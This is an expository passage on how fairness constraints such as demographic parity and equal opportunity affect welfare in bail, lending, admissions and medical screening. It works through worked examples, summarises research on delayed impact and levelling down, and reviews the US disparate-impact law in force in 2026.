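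The proofs show that a court must give something up, but not what. To choose between the measures, the court has to decide how bad it is to jail someone who would have done no harm, and how bad it is to release someone who attacks a neighbour. Those are judgements about welfare, which cannot be derived from the equation.

### Pricing parity in detention and crime

In *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) tried to work out how much parity would reduce public safety in Broward County. They took 3,377 of the Black and White defendants in ProPublica's data and estimated each one's chance of being arrested for a violent crime within two years. They then looked for the rules that would prevent the most violent crime while detaining 30% of defendants.

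With no parity constraint, the best rule is to detain everyone above a single level of risk. That would mean detaining 40% of Black defendants and 18% of White ones. To satisfy a parity constraint, the court needs a higher cut-off for Black defendants and a lower one for White defendants. It releases some people it would otherwise have detained as dangerous, and fills the places with people it would otherwise have released. They tested three constraints:

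| Constraint | Increase in violent crime | Detainees who are low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates (demographic parity) | 9% | 17% |
| Equal detention rates among people who would not reoffend (equal opportunity) | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

"Low risk" here means the single cut-off would have released the person. So under demographic parity, about one in six people in jail would be there only because of the constraint.

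This analysis comes closer to the welfare argument than Hardt and colleagues' profit figures, because violent crime and jail affect people directly. But the study again assumes equal stakes by treating every detention as equally harmful. A man who loses his job and his flat after three weeks in jail counts the same as one who had neither. If detention does more damage to Black defendants on average, a rule that detains fewer of them could be justified even if it led to some extra crime, though that would also depend on who the additional victims were. The study contains no estimate of how the damage differs by race or who those victims would be, and it has to rely on arrests to identify who committed a crime.

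### What is in force in late 2026

The federal government has been abandoning disparate-impact enforcement since April 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order against it. According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), the order is meant to end the use of such liability "to the maximum degree possible". The statute that governs hiring has not changed, though, so the legal position differs by field.

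In employment, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded on June 9, 2026 that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. It argues that employers who can be liable for a disparity alone, whatever their likely intent, will start making decisions by race to avoid one. It therefore reads each of the three steps in the employer's favour. On its reading, a practice need only rationally serve a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks are presumed job-related. The worker must prove that the practice caused the gap and that an alternative would work just as well.

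The opinion does not bind courts. Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that claims under state law also survive. The opinion describes the Guidelines as "still in effect today". The EEOC listed their rescission among its plans in July, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The four-fifths rule remains in effect until a final rule withdrawing it takes effect. The federal Office of Personnel Management has already removed the Guidelines from its hiring regulations, effective July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026).

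The law on lending has changed further. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from Regulation B, the rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the revised rule took effect on July 21, 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations are suing to overturn it, but they did not ask the court to suspend it, so lenders are subject to it for now. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) expects written arguments to run until January 12, 2027.

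The rules for schools and universities have changed in a similar way. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported in July that the Education Department will treat a policy that disproportionately harms one group of students as discrimination only if the harm is intentional.

Some cities and states have done the opposite. New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs in the city must have an independent auditor examine it within the year before its use, and must publish a summary of the results. The summary gives selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, with each rate divided by the highest. For tools that give a score, the auditor instead uses the share of each group scoring above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer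 can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though someone may cite the figure in a lawsuit.

Under California regulations that took effect in October 2025, by contrast, an employer's efforts to test an automated system for bias, the results, and the employer's response are all relevant evidence in a discrimination case.

### Why count at all?

A count requires no estimate of anyone's welfare. Two people with the same lists of applicants and hires will calculate the same ratio, even if they agree on little else. If a lender had to report how much its refusals reduced people's welfare, it could pick figures that made its policy look good, and an outsider could not easily detect this.

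That is a strong reason to collect counts, and the welfare argument doesn't refute it. But being easy to calculate doesn't make a ratio the right thing to equalize. The lender in the opening example made both groups equally better off when it selected group B at twice the rate of group A. An auditor could have verified that the ratio of the two rates was 0.5, far below four-fifths.

Counting is also easy because institutions already record whom they select. In hiring, they do this partly because of the law. Under the Guidelines, employers must keep records of selections by race and sex. If an employer has no such records and employs few people from a group, the agencies may infer adverse impact from their absence. Larger employers have also had to report the make-up of their workforce every year since 1966. Greene (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic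 Data on U.S. Workers* that the EEOC voted 2–1 in July to propose ending this requirement. The workforce reports alone are not enough to calculate a selection rate, since they cover employees but not applicants.

Even a law requiring employers to publish selection rates may produce few of them. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had students search the websites of 391 employers for the disclosures required by New York City's Local Law 144, and the students found 18 audit reports. Employers have wide discretion over whether the law covers their software, so a missing report doesn't prove a violation. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 in the same group. Outsiders can check an employer's selection rate only if someone forces the employer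 to release it, and an authority with that power could also require employers to ask rejected candidates what happened to them next.

The remaining reason for counting is that a gap in selection rates can be evidence of discrimination, which matters more when nobody can explain why a system rejected someone. Burrows (2026) makes this case in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, drawing on experience as a former chair of the EEOC. On this view, a disparity justifies making an employer show that its software measures what the job requires. Even the Office of Legal Counsel accepts statistics as one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination.

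Selection rates can be unequal for a good reason, as in the diabetes example, and equal rates can coexist with a deliberate attempt to keep people out. The Supreme Court will soon consider a dispute of the second kind, in which parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, say the school district designed admissions to four selective middle schools to disadvantage Asian American children. The case was dismissed because those children were not underrepresented among admitted students relative to their share of applicants. In October the court agreed to decide whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). If the court decides that it must, an institution that had meant to discriminate would have a complete defence if it passed a parity check.

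A ratio is much less useful as a warning once an employer aims for it. When the United States Employment Service ranked people within ethnic groups, the ratio came out near 1 for any test, good or bad. New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because White candidates did better on it and the city feared a disparate-impact claim. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results was itself discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel uses the case to argue that the threat of liability turns evidence into a quota. But its objection is to treating people differently by race, and would hold even if everyone in New Haven had ended up better off.

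The welfare objection to aiming for a ratio is different, and the agencies' own example can illustrate it. The employer who hired 60% of White applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants had a ratio of 0.75. It could reach four-fifths by hiring more American Indian applicants, but it could also do so by cutting the White hiring rate to 56% and leaving those jobs empty, which would get no more American Indian applicants hired.

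## 2018: loans that lower the borrower's credit score

Being selected for a loan is riskier than being selected for a job, because a borrower who defaults may end up worse off than if the bank had turned her away. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) modelled this risk in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* and found that parity can raise the average credit score of the group it is meant to protect, leave it unchanged or lower it.

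### When a loan stops helping

Every applicant in the model has a credit score, and people with higher scores are more likely to repay. Repaying a loan raises the borrower's score, defaulting lowers it, and a refusal has no effect. Let p be an applicant's chance of repaying, g the points she gains if she repays and l the points she loses if she defaults. If the bank lends to her, her expected change in score is

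p × g − (1 − p) × l

which is positive only when p is above l / (g + l). The expected-utility models of 1976 contain the same calculation, but there the gains and losses usually belonged to the institution.

In Liu and colleagues' simulation, repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, so a loan raises the expected score only for people with more than a two-thirds chance of repaying. For an applicant with a 60% chance, the expected change is 0.6 × 75 − 0.4 × 150 = −15 points. If the score measures her welfare, her selection benefit is negative, and she can expect to be better off without the loan.

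If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank makes money only on applicants with more than an 80% chance of repaying. It will therefore refuse the applicant at 60%, but also one at 75%, whose credit score a loan would have raised by about 19 points on average.

Liu and colleagues assume that any loan the bank expects to profit from also raises the borrower's expected score. Under this assumption, a bank interested only in profit never lowers a group's average score. If repayment adds 75 points to a score and default removes 150, the assumption holds when a default costs the bank more than twice what a repaid loan earns. This might not be true of a lender charging very high interest. If it lost only as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, it would expect to profit from anyone with a better than even chance of repaying, including some people whose scores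 would be expected to fall.

### The outcome curve

To measure how a whole group fares, Liu and colleagues use the average change in its members' scores, counting zero for anyone the bank refuses:

Δμ = Σ π(x) × τ(x) × Δ(x)

Here π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the chance that the bank lends to someone with that score, and Δ(x) is the expected change for a borrower with that score. The outcome curve plots Δμ against the group's selection rate. Since the bank lends to the highest scorers first, the curve rises while the next borrower has more than a two-thirds chance of repaying, then falls.

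Suppose a protected group has 100 members, in five bands of 20:

| Selection rate | Repayment chance in the last band added | Expected change for a borrower in that band | Average change across the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +52.5 | +10.5 |
| 40% | 70% | +7.5 | +12.0 |
| 60% | 60% | −15.0 | +9.0 |
| 80% | 50% | −37.5 | +1.5 |
| 100% | 40% | −60.0 | −10.5 |

A profit-maximizing bank with the 80% break-even point stops after the first band, which gives the group an average gain of 10.5 points. Liu and colleagues compare other policies with that one:

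- *Relative improvement* means the group does better than under the profit-maximizing bank. Here that happens at selection rates between 20% and 50%.
- *Relative harm* means it does worse, which happens below 20% and above 50%.
- *Active harm* means its average score falls, which happens above 82.5%.

The average change in score does not show all the harm. At a selection rate of 80%, the group still gains 1.5 points per person, but 40 of the 80 borrowers can expect to lose points. Liu and colleagues leave individual outcomes to future work.

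### Where parity falls on the curve

Under demographic parity, the bank chooses the most profitable selection rate that it can apply to both groups, which depends heavily on their relative sizes. Suppose 90% of the majority have a 95% chance of repaying, and the rest are bad risks. If a repaid loan earns 1 unit and a default costs 4, an extra loan to the majority earns 0.75 units on average. An extra loan to the protected group loses an average of 0.5 units in the 70% band, 1 unit in the 60% band and 2 units in the lowest band.

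If the groups are equally large, the bank raises the shared rate to 40% and stops there, because the next pair of loans would lose money. That happens to be the best possible rate for the protected group, although the majority's rate drops from 90% to 40%. If the majority is nine times as large, every loan to the protected group comes with nine profitable loans to the majority, worth 6.75 units in total. The bank then lends to 90% of both groups, accepting bad loans to the protected group to keep its business with the majority, and the protected group's average credit score falls by 4.5 points.

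The bank could satisfy demographic parity with a shared rate of 40% as well as with one of 90%, so a regulator could avoid the harm by also forbidding loans to people below the two-thirds mark. But choosing that mark requires knowing how loans affect borrowers, which is the information critics say parity leaves out.

Equal opportunity can also lead to too many loans. Liu and colleagues found some settings where equal opportunity harms the protected group while demographic parity helps it, and others where the reverse is true. They proved that equal opportunity is the safer of the two when the groups' score distributions differ only in that one is shifted down by a fixed amount, repayment rises linearly with the score, and lending to everyone above the protected group's average score would raise that group's scores.

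Equal opportunity can even reduce lending to the protected group. Suppose 30 of its 100 members have a 95% chance of repaying and the other 70 have a 5% chance. The majority also has 100 members, 50 with a 90% chance and 50 with a 60% chance. A profit-maximizing bank lends to 30 people in the protected group and 50 in the majority, which covers 89% of the people who would repay in the protected group but only 60% in the majority. To equalize those shares at the least loss of profit, the bank refuses about 10 of the 30 protected borrowers, whose credit scores would have risen by about 64 points on average.

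### The simulation with real scores

Liu and colleagues then tested the criteria on the 2003 credit scores, ranging from 300 to 850, that Hardt, Price and Srebro had used to compare lenders' profits. They kept two groups, Black and non-Hispanic White people, weighted at 18% and 82%, and estimated each group's chance of repayment at each score.

When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score, while equal opportunity and profit maximization raised it by similar amounts. When a default cost ten times as much, none of the three policies lowered the average score. The bank then needs about a 91% chance of repayment to break even, so it makes fewer loans to both groups, and demographic parity's shared lending rate is less likely to reach people whose scores would fall if they borrowed.

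The simulation takes the repayment rates from data, but the 75-point gain for repaying and the 150-point loss for defaulting are assumptions. If a default lowered the score by only 75 points, a loan would raise the expected score of anyone with a better than even chance of repaying, and demographic parity would have to expand lending much further before it did harm.

In the simulation, the number of points a borrower gains by repaying or loses by defaulting doesn't depend on her race. The harm therefore comes from lending to people who are likely to default, not from loans mattering more to one group than to another. The simulation is good evidence for the complaint that parity ignores harm to the people selected, but it doesn't show that the stakes of repaying or defaulting differ by group.

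### What the score leaves out

A credit score affects a borrower's welfare but doesn't capture all of it. The applicant with a 60% chance of repaying might use the loan to fix the car she drives to work, and she would be right to want it if the repair were worth more to her than the 15 points she can expect to lose. The score can also understate the harm, since debt collectors may pursue her if she defaults.

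Liu and colleagues point out that many of their results still hold if Δμ stands for a change in well-being instead of a change in average score. But the shape of their curve requires the benefit of a loan to rise with the borrower's score, which is doubtful for well-being. People with low scores have few other ways to borrow, so a loan they repay could help them more than it would help someone with a high score.

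The definition of default causes a related problem. In the data, a person defaulted if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account during the following 18 to 24 months. That includes a borrower who pays off the new loan on schedule but neglects an old credit card, and one who repays everything four months late. Late payment does hurt a credit score, so the definition suits the model's measure. But the borrower who repaid late still had the use of the money, and she may well be glad she borrowed it.

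The model also assumes that a refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a refusal can lower a score slightly, and they show how to include the effect. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) run one simulation that keeps the 75-point gain for repayment and the 150-point loss for default but subtracts 50 points for a refusal. The applicant at 60% would then lose 15 points on average with the loan and 50 without it, and borrowing would be the better option for anyone with more than a 44% chance of repaying. The 50-point penalty is also an assumption, and a large one, but a smaller penalty would still move the break-even point below two-thirds.

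Errors in the scores can also strengthen the case for parity. If a bank systematically underestimates a group's chances of repaying, it lends too little to that group under any of the three policies. Suppose the bank thinks an applicant has a 60% chance of repaying when she really has a 75% chance. A parity rule that gets her the loan raises her expected score by about 19 points, although the bank's estimate implied that the loan would lower her score. Liu and colleagues proved that such underestimation widens the range of cases in which parity helps.

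Blattner and Nelson (2021) found that widely used US credit scores are noisier for historically under-served groups, mainly because their credit files contain less information. Noise makes some people look worse than they are and others look better, so this finding doesn't establish that the bank underestimates the group as a whole.

### Choosing loans by their outcome

A bank that knew the outcome curve would not need parity. Liu and colleagues propose that the bank maximize the protected group's average change in score while giving up no more than a fixed amount of profit. In the example with five bands, the bank earns 10 units from the protected group by lending to 20% of it. Lending to 40% would maximize the group's average gain but eliminate that profit. A bank willing to give up 5 units would lend to 30%, for an average gain of 11.25 points.

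The curve is hard to know, but the proposal assumes that someone can already predict how loans will affect borrowers. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) relaxes this assumption with an algorithm that needs no formula for the effect, but the bank must have data on how applicants fared after its earlier decisions. Collecting such data takes years, and a bank that never lends to people with low scores has no record of how they fare as borrowers.

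### More than one round

Liu and colleagues follow each loan for a single round because, they argue, the wider economy may matter more than the bank's policy over longer periods. Simulations with many rounds support their claim that a parity rule cannot guarantee improvement. The results differ more on what goes wrong, partly because the simulations are based on different assumptions about what happens to people between rounds.

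Srinivasan's *ML-fairness-gym* (2020) summarizes the closest extension, by D'Amour and other researchers at Google. They let applicants return for further loans, with each repayment or default changing their group's average score. Equal opportunity had done about as well as profit maximization in Liu and colleagues' simulation, but here, over many rounds, a bank that enforced it lent too freely to the group with lower scores, and the gap between the groups grew wider than under a profit-maximizing bank. The disadvantaged group also received significantly more loans, however, and Srinivasan notes that it could be called better or worse off depending on whether welfare means credit scores or access to credit.

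The same simulations showed that a lender can satisfy parity in each year but not over several years combined. Suppose a bank lends to half of the qualified applicants in each group one year and to nine-tenths of them the next. One group has 100 qualified applicants each year, while the other has 20 and then 80. The bank satisfies equal opportunity in both years, but over the two years together it has lent to 70% of the first group's qualified applicants and 82% of the second's. *FairSense* (2025) describes how a lender that satisfies demographic parity at launch can also drift away from it as defaults lower one group's scores. The speed of the drift depends on the penalty for default and on the cut-off.

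Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, studied wealth instead of credit scores. Their simulator contains 12,000 men and 12,000 women, and the men start out richer. A repaid loan makes the borrower wealthier, and people apply more often if their group is wealthy or has recently had loans approved. They trained lenders to anticipate these reactions, with these results:

| What the lender pursued | Final wealth gap | Total profit, millions |
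|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 1,181 | 7.5 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal lending to qualified applicants | 1,087 | 7.4 |
| Profit, with a penalty for the wealth gap | 47 | 4.9 |

The equal-opportunity lender soon satisfied its constraint and from then on behaved much like the lender that pursued only profit. Women gradually stopped applying, but the constraint did not account for this because it covers only applicants. Penalizing the wealth gap worked far less well when the lender was trained without anticipating people's reactions. That lender ended with a gap of 745 and very little profit.

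Palit and colleagues present the failure of equal opportunity as a case of delayed impact, but it differs from the one Liu and colleagues described. A default in the simulator costs the borrower nothing, so no loan can leave her poorer. The experiment shows that treating applicants equally can leave a wealth gap in place, but it cannot test whether parity harms people by causing lenders to lend them too much.

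A lender that plans over a longer period can also give up less utility to be fair. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) concludes that the trade-off between fairness and utility is "largely an artifact of the short horizon". But it defines fairness as a limit on the gap between the groups' average scores, so its result favours policies that invest in raising scores and doesn't justify equal selection rates.

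Valdrighi and colleagues found a similar benefit after only one round, using the 2003 scores. They considered applicants just below the bank's break-even point, who are slightly unprofitable today but become good customers if they repay and return with higher scores. When a repaid loan earned 1 unit, a default cost 5 and the scores moved by 75, 150 and 50 points, lowering the cut-off for Black applicants from about 655 to about 580 reduced the bank's later losses. The cut-off for White applicants did not change.

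That policy came from a rule that reduces the rejection rate of the worse-off group without raising anyone else's. A rule that equalized the two groups' rejection rates, which amounts to demographic parity, also raised the cut-off for White applicants from about 600 to as much as 700. The bank lost more on the White majority than it gained on Black applicants, and its later losses were lowest when it ignored fairness. Both rules used the rejection rate as the measure of fairness, so a borrower who defaulted and lost 150 points counted as harmed only if the bank refused her next application.

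In another of their simulations, credit scores could only fall. Lending to more Black applicants then led to more defaults and made the group less creditworthy. The bank's predictions still became more accurate, because after the group's scores had dropped, more of the people it rejected really were bad risks.

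## 2018 to 2026: when enforcing parity leaves both groups with less

Some loans harm the people who get them. But even when being selected benefits everyone, parity can leave both groups worse off if the institution meets the criterion by selecting fewer people from each. Hu and Chen proved in 2019 that this can happen with a common type of classifier. This resembles what philosophers call levelling down, which means reducing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. Philosophers disagree about whether levelling down is an improvement in any respect.

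### Reading welfare weights off a classifier

Before turning to that result, Hu and Chen (2018), in *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification*, asked what a classifier's decisions imply about how much each person's welfare counts. They imagined a planner who can give as many loans as the classifier approves and wants to maximize the weighted sum of everyone's utility, w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ. They then asked which weights would lead her to choose exactly the people the classifier chose.

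Let m be an applicant's selection benefit. Lending to that applicant adds w × m to the planner's total, so she lends to whoever has the highest w × m, then the next highest, until the loans run out. Her choices match the classifier's if w × m puts the applicants in the same order as their scores. That gives

w = f(score) × k / m

where f is any function that rises with the score and k is a constant. Applicants with equal scores therefore need weights inversely proportional to their benefits.

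Suppose a rich applicant and a poor applicant have the same score, and a loan would bring 2 units of welfare to the rich one and 8 to the poor one. A bank that goes by the score alone is indifferent between them. The planner would be indifferent only if she valued a unit of welfare for the rich applicant four times as much as a unit for the poor one. Hu and Chen assume that a loan matters less to people with higher incomes, so the weight that the bank's rule implicitly places on an applicant's welfare rises with both income and score, and the two effects multiply.

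Hu and Chen proved in 2019 that weights of this kind exist for any classifier trained to minimize its errors. Supporters of the expected-utility approach had made a similar calculation about Cole's model in the 1970s. In both cases, some set of weights fits any selection at all, so finding the weights doesn't show that anyone at the bank holds those values. Usually many sets fit, because a yes-or-no decision shows only that w × m was at least as high for the successful applicants as for the others. Hu and Chen assume that every selection benefit is positive, which rules out loans that leave the borrower worse off.

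Going from the planner's choice to a classifier is harder, because the classifiers in the 2019 paper draw a straight boundary through the data, and no straight boundary can produce some of the selections a planner might want. Hu and Chen give an algorithm that lists every selection such a boundary can produce. The number of steps grows as d × nᵈ for n people and d recorded characteristics, which is about 10³¹ for 1,000 people and 10 characteristics.

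### A stricter constraint and fewer selections

For their main result, Hu and Chen used a support vector machine. This type of classifier treats each applicant as a point in space, with one coordinate for each recorded characteristic, and selects everyone on one side of a boundary. Training places the boundary to minimize a penalty for points that lie on the wrong side or too close to it. They added a standard parity constraint:

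|(1/n) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) × dᵢ| ≤ ε

Here zᵢ is 1 if person i belongs to the protected group and 0 otherwise, z̄ is that group's share of the data, and dᵢ is the person's distance from the boundary, negative on the rejected side. The left-hand side is proportional to the gap between the two groups' average distances, and the tolerance ε limits that gap, so a smaller ε counts as fairer. Researchers use this constraint instead of limiting the gap in selection rates directly, which would make the training problem much harder to solve.

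As ε shrinks, the boundary moves gradually, but the decision about a person changes only when the boundary passes her. Hu and Chen proved that over some ranges of ε it passes nobody. The classifier then satisfies a stricter fairness constraint and fits the data less well, but every applicant gets the same decision as before. At other points, the only change is that someone loses her place. One group's selection rate then falls, the other's stays the same, and the institution's predictions get worse, so the classifier with the looser constraint Pareto-dominates the stricter one.

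Several such steps can leave both groups worse off. A bank might go from selecting 26 women and 35 men, out of 100 each, to selecting 25 women and 33 men. The gap would shrink from nine to eight, but fewer women and fewer men would be selected. An institution that always preferred the smaller gap would violate the Pareto principle, an axiom of welfare economics under which a planner must prefer whatever everybody else prefers.

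The paper's 2020 published version includes a test on the Adult dataset, which records whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. Hu and Chen treated a prediction of high income as if it decided access to credit, and compared women with men. Above a tolerance of about 0.175, the constraint had no effect. As they tightened it, women generally received more positive decisions and men fewer, but neither group's rate moved steadily in one direction, and some of the stricter settings were Pareto-dominated. Hu and Chen suggest that a practitioner who puts welfare first might prefer a tolerance of about 0.045 to one of about 0.015.

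The test is evidence against always choosing the strictest setting, but much weaker evidence against having a constraint at all, since women tended to gain from it. It also compares only group totals. Even if fewer women get a positive decision at the stricter setting, some may get one who would not have at the more lenient setting. An institution can find and avoid the dominated settings with Hu and Chen's algorithm, which computes both groups' selection rates for every value of ε in roughly the time it takes to train a single ordinary classifier.

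They measure a group's welfare by its share of positive decisions, so the equal-stakes assumption is built into their model. They mention other measures, including some that count a mistaken positive decision as a harm, but don't use them. The result therefore doesn't support the complaint that counts omit the size of benefits, but defenders of counting can't dismiss it by saying that welfare is too hard to measure.

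Hu and Chen concede that a gap between groups is sometimes objectionable in itself, and that closing it can then matter more than how much the disadvantaged group has.

### Is equality worth having if nobody gains?

Suppose two groups of equal size have average welfare of 9 and 7. A policy lowers the first to 7 and does nothing for the second. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must accept that this is an improvement in at least one respect, although it benefits nobody. According to the levelling-down objection, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous, it is not an improvement in any respect.

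Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, illustrate the objection with a policy that ends inequality in public housing by abolishing public housing. They also describe a harsher case from Thomas Christiano and Will Braynen. A lifeboat with three passengers will sink unless one goes overboard, and if nobody does, all three are made equal by drowning. People who find the objection convincing often hold the person-affecting view, that one outcome cannot be worse than another unless it is worse for someone.

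Most egalitarians reply that equality is only one of the things they value. These pluralists can say that levelling down makes things better in one respect and worse overall. Whether they will say so depends on how heavily they weigh the gap. Let A and B be the two groups' average welfare, with A the higher, and suppose a pluralist scores outcomes by

(A + B)/2 − c × (A − B) = (½ − c) × A + (½ + c) × B

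where c is the weight on the gap. If c is below ½, lowering A alone always lowers the score. With c at ¼, for example, the original outcome scores 7.5 and the levelled one 7. If c is 1, the original outcome scores only 6, and the pluralist prefers to level down. A pluralist can therefore reject levelling down in practice, but only by limiting how much equality counts.

Pluralists still accept that abolishing public housing would be good in one respect. Christiano and Braynen deny even that, because on their account the principle of equality itself favours outcomes in which everyone is better off. Prioritarians avoid the problem by giving extra weight to benefits for the worse off, as in the priority-weighted sum, and no weight to the gap between them and the better off. Since levelling down benefits nobody, prioritarians have no reason to approve of it.

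Equality may also be valuable for its effects, such as less stigma or envy, and levelling down could sometimes produce them. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this in principle, but argue that developers of fair machine learning don't collect the kind of evidence needed to justify levelling down on those grounds.

### How software levels down

A strict parity constraint prevents a developer from weighing equality against other values, as a pluralist would. The developer rejects any classifier whose gap exceeds the limit, however well both groups would do under it, and chooses among the rest by accuracy. Mittelstadt and colleagues call this "strict egalitarianism by default", because most developers never decided that equality was all that mattered.

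Demographic parity holds whenever the institution selects the same share of each group, whether that is nobody, everybody or any share in between, so it doesn't require levelling down. The developer's pursuit of accuracy determines the share. Reversing a decision reduces accuracy least where the classifier was least sure of it, and both groups contain such cases. The way to close a gap with the least loss of accuracy is therefore often to accept some borderline people in the group that is behind and reject some in the group that is ahead.

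Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among White patients. Suppose 100 people in each group will develop the disease, and the system flags 80 of the White patients and 60 of the Black patients. The hospital first flags more borderline Black patients, which catches ten more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. It decides that going further would cause too many false alarms, so it equalizes the groups at 70 by flagging fewer borderline White patients. This misses ten cancers that the system would have caught, without helping any Black patients.

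If the hospital could scan only a fixed number of people, it might have to flag fewer White patients in order to scan more Black ones. That would be redistribution, like moving loans from one group to the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues object instead to losses that don't help anyone else.

They also ran introductory examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. With Fairlearn, they enforced three parity criteria, one at a time, on the Adult data, after letting the models become complex enough to treat men and women differently. With AI Fairness 360, they used a set of German credit records. Each time, the rate rose in the group that had been behind and fell in the group that had been ahead. As they acknowledge, this doesn't establish levelling down, because one group's loss may have been necessary for the other's gain. Developers usually report only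 the gap between the groups, so readers can't tell who gained and who lost.

The paper's stronger evidence comes from a study of fairness methods in computer vision by Dominik Zietlow and others. Most of the methods narrowed the gap between groups in correct detections by lowering the average detection rate in every group. The probable cause was a general loss of quality. The developers had measured errors on the training images, where such models make almost none, so they had no reliable way to identify a fairer model.

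Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead, such as catching at least 75% of cancers in each, and accepting some loss of accuracy. Lowering the better group's rate never helps a hospital meet a minimum, so it has no incentive to level down. This remedy still judges the algorithm by counting, though, and choosing the minimum requires deciding how bad a missed cancer is compared with a needless scan.

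### A policy that nobody on the committee prefers

Another version of the Pareto argument concerns the people who set the policy. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argued that equalizing error rates can harm members of all groups, because it may require treating low-risk people in one group as high-risk and high-risk people in another as low-risk. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) went further in a longer paper with the same title, concluding that formal definitions of fairness typically lead to policies that are "strongly Pareto dominated". *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) defines this to mean that there is a feasible alternative that every person under consideration strictly prefers.

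That paper uses college admissions as its running example. Suppose a college has 200 places and these applicants:

| | Chance of graduating | Number of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, stronger | 90% | 100 |
| Group A, weaker | 10% | 100 |
| Group B, stronger | 70% | 100 |
| Group B, weaker | 30% | 100 |

In each group, 100 of the 200 applicants would graduate if admitted. The college predicts graduation less accurately in group B, where the applicants who would graduate are more similar to those who would not.

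Equalized odds requires the two groups to have equal selection rates among applicants who would graduate, and also among those who would not. Under this rule, the college does best by taking 100 people from each group. From group B, it takes the 100 stronger applicants, of whom 70 graduate. If it did the same in group A, 90 would graduate, and the selection rates would differ. So it takes only 75 of the stronger applicants from group A and gives the other 25 places to weaker ones. Group A then also has 70 graduates, for a total of 140.

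Suppose the college instead admits 90 of the stronger applicants from group A, and from group B all 100 of the stronger applicants plus 10 of the weaker ones. It can expect 81 + 70 + 3 = 154 graduates, and it has 10 more students from group B. Members of the admissions committee who want more graduates will prefer this policy, and so will those who want to admit more people from group B.

The general result allows committee members to disagree about how much to favour a group, but assumes they agree on how to rank the applicants within it. Under that assumption, a policy is dominated unless it sets a cut-off for each group and takes the applicants above it. Equalized odds can rule out such a policy by forcing a college to pass over a stronger applicant for a weaker one from the same group.

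Demographic parity doesn't have that problem here. The college could satisfy it by admitting the best 100 from each group, which would produce 160 graduates, the most possible with 200 places. Admitting more people from group B would mean fewer graduates, so committee members could reasonably disagree about whether to do it.

Only the committee members' preferences count in this example, and the applicants would see it differently. The policy with 154 graduates admits 10 fewer people from group A than equalized odds would. Because the number of places is fixed, one applicant can gain only if another loses, so showing that the policy is better for the committee does not show that it is better for the applicants. In that respect, the example is closer to the expected-utility models of the 1970s than to the welfare argument.

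### What changes when the classifier can use group membership

In *Fairness May Backfire*, Yang, Chang and Chen (2026) worked out when parity moves selections from one group to another and when it leaves both with less. They studied the best possible classifier, the one with the lowest expected loss from errors given complete knowledge of the population. This sets aside the effects of small samples and poor training. Their answer depends on whether the classifier may use group membership.

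If a selection rule may use group membership, the best way to satisfy a parity criterion is to raise the cut-off for the group with the higher rate and lower it for the other. The disadvantaged group's rate never falls and the advantaged group's never rises, and tightening the constraint can only move the rates further in those directions. Yang and colleagues proved this for demographic parity, equal opportunity, and equal selection rates among the unqualified.

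If the classifier may not use group membership, people with the same recorded characteristics get the same decision. The best classifier then raises the cut-off for characteristics that are more typical of the advantaged group and lowers it for those more typical of the disadvantaged group. But some members of each group, whom Yang and colleagues call masked candidates, have characteristics more typical of the other group.

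Suppose a bank knows only which of three profiles an applicant has. It earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment.

| | Members of group A | Members of group B | Chance of repaying | Profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile 1 | 40 | 10 | 82% | +0.10 |
| Profile 2 | 30 | 30 | 95% | +0.75 |
| Profile 3 | 30 | 60 | 60% | −1.00 |

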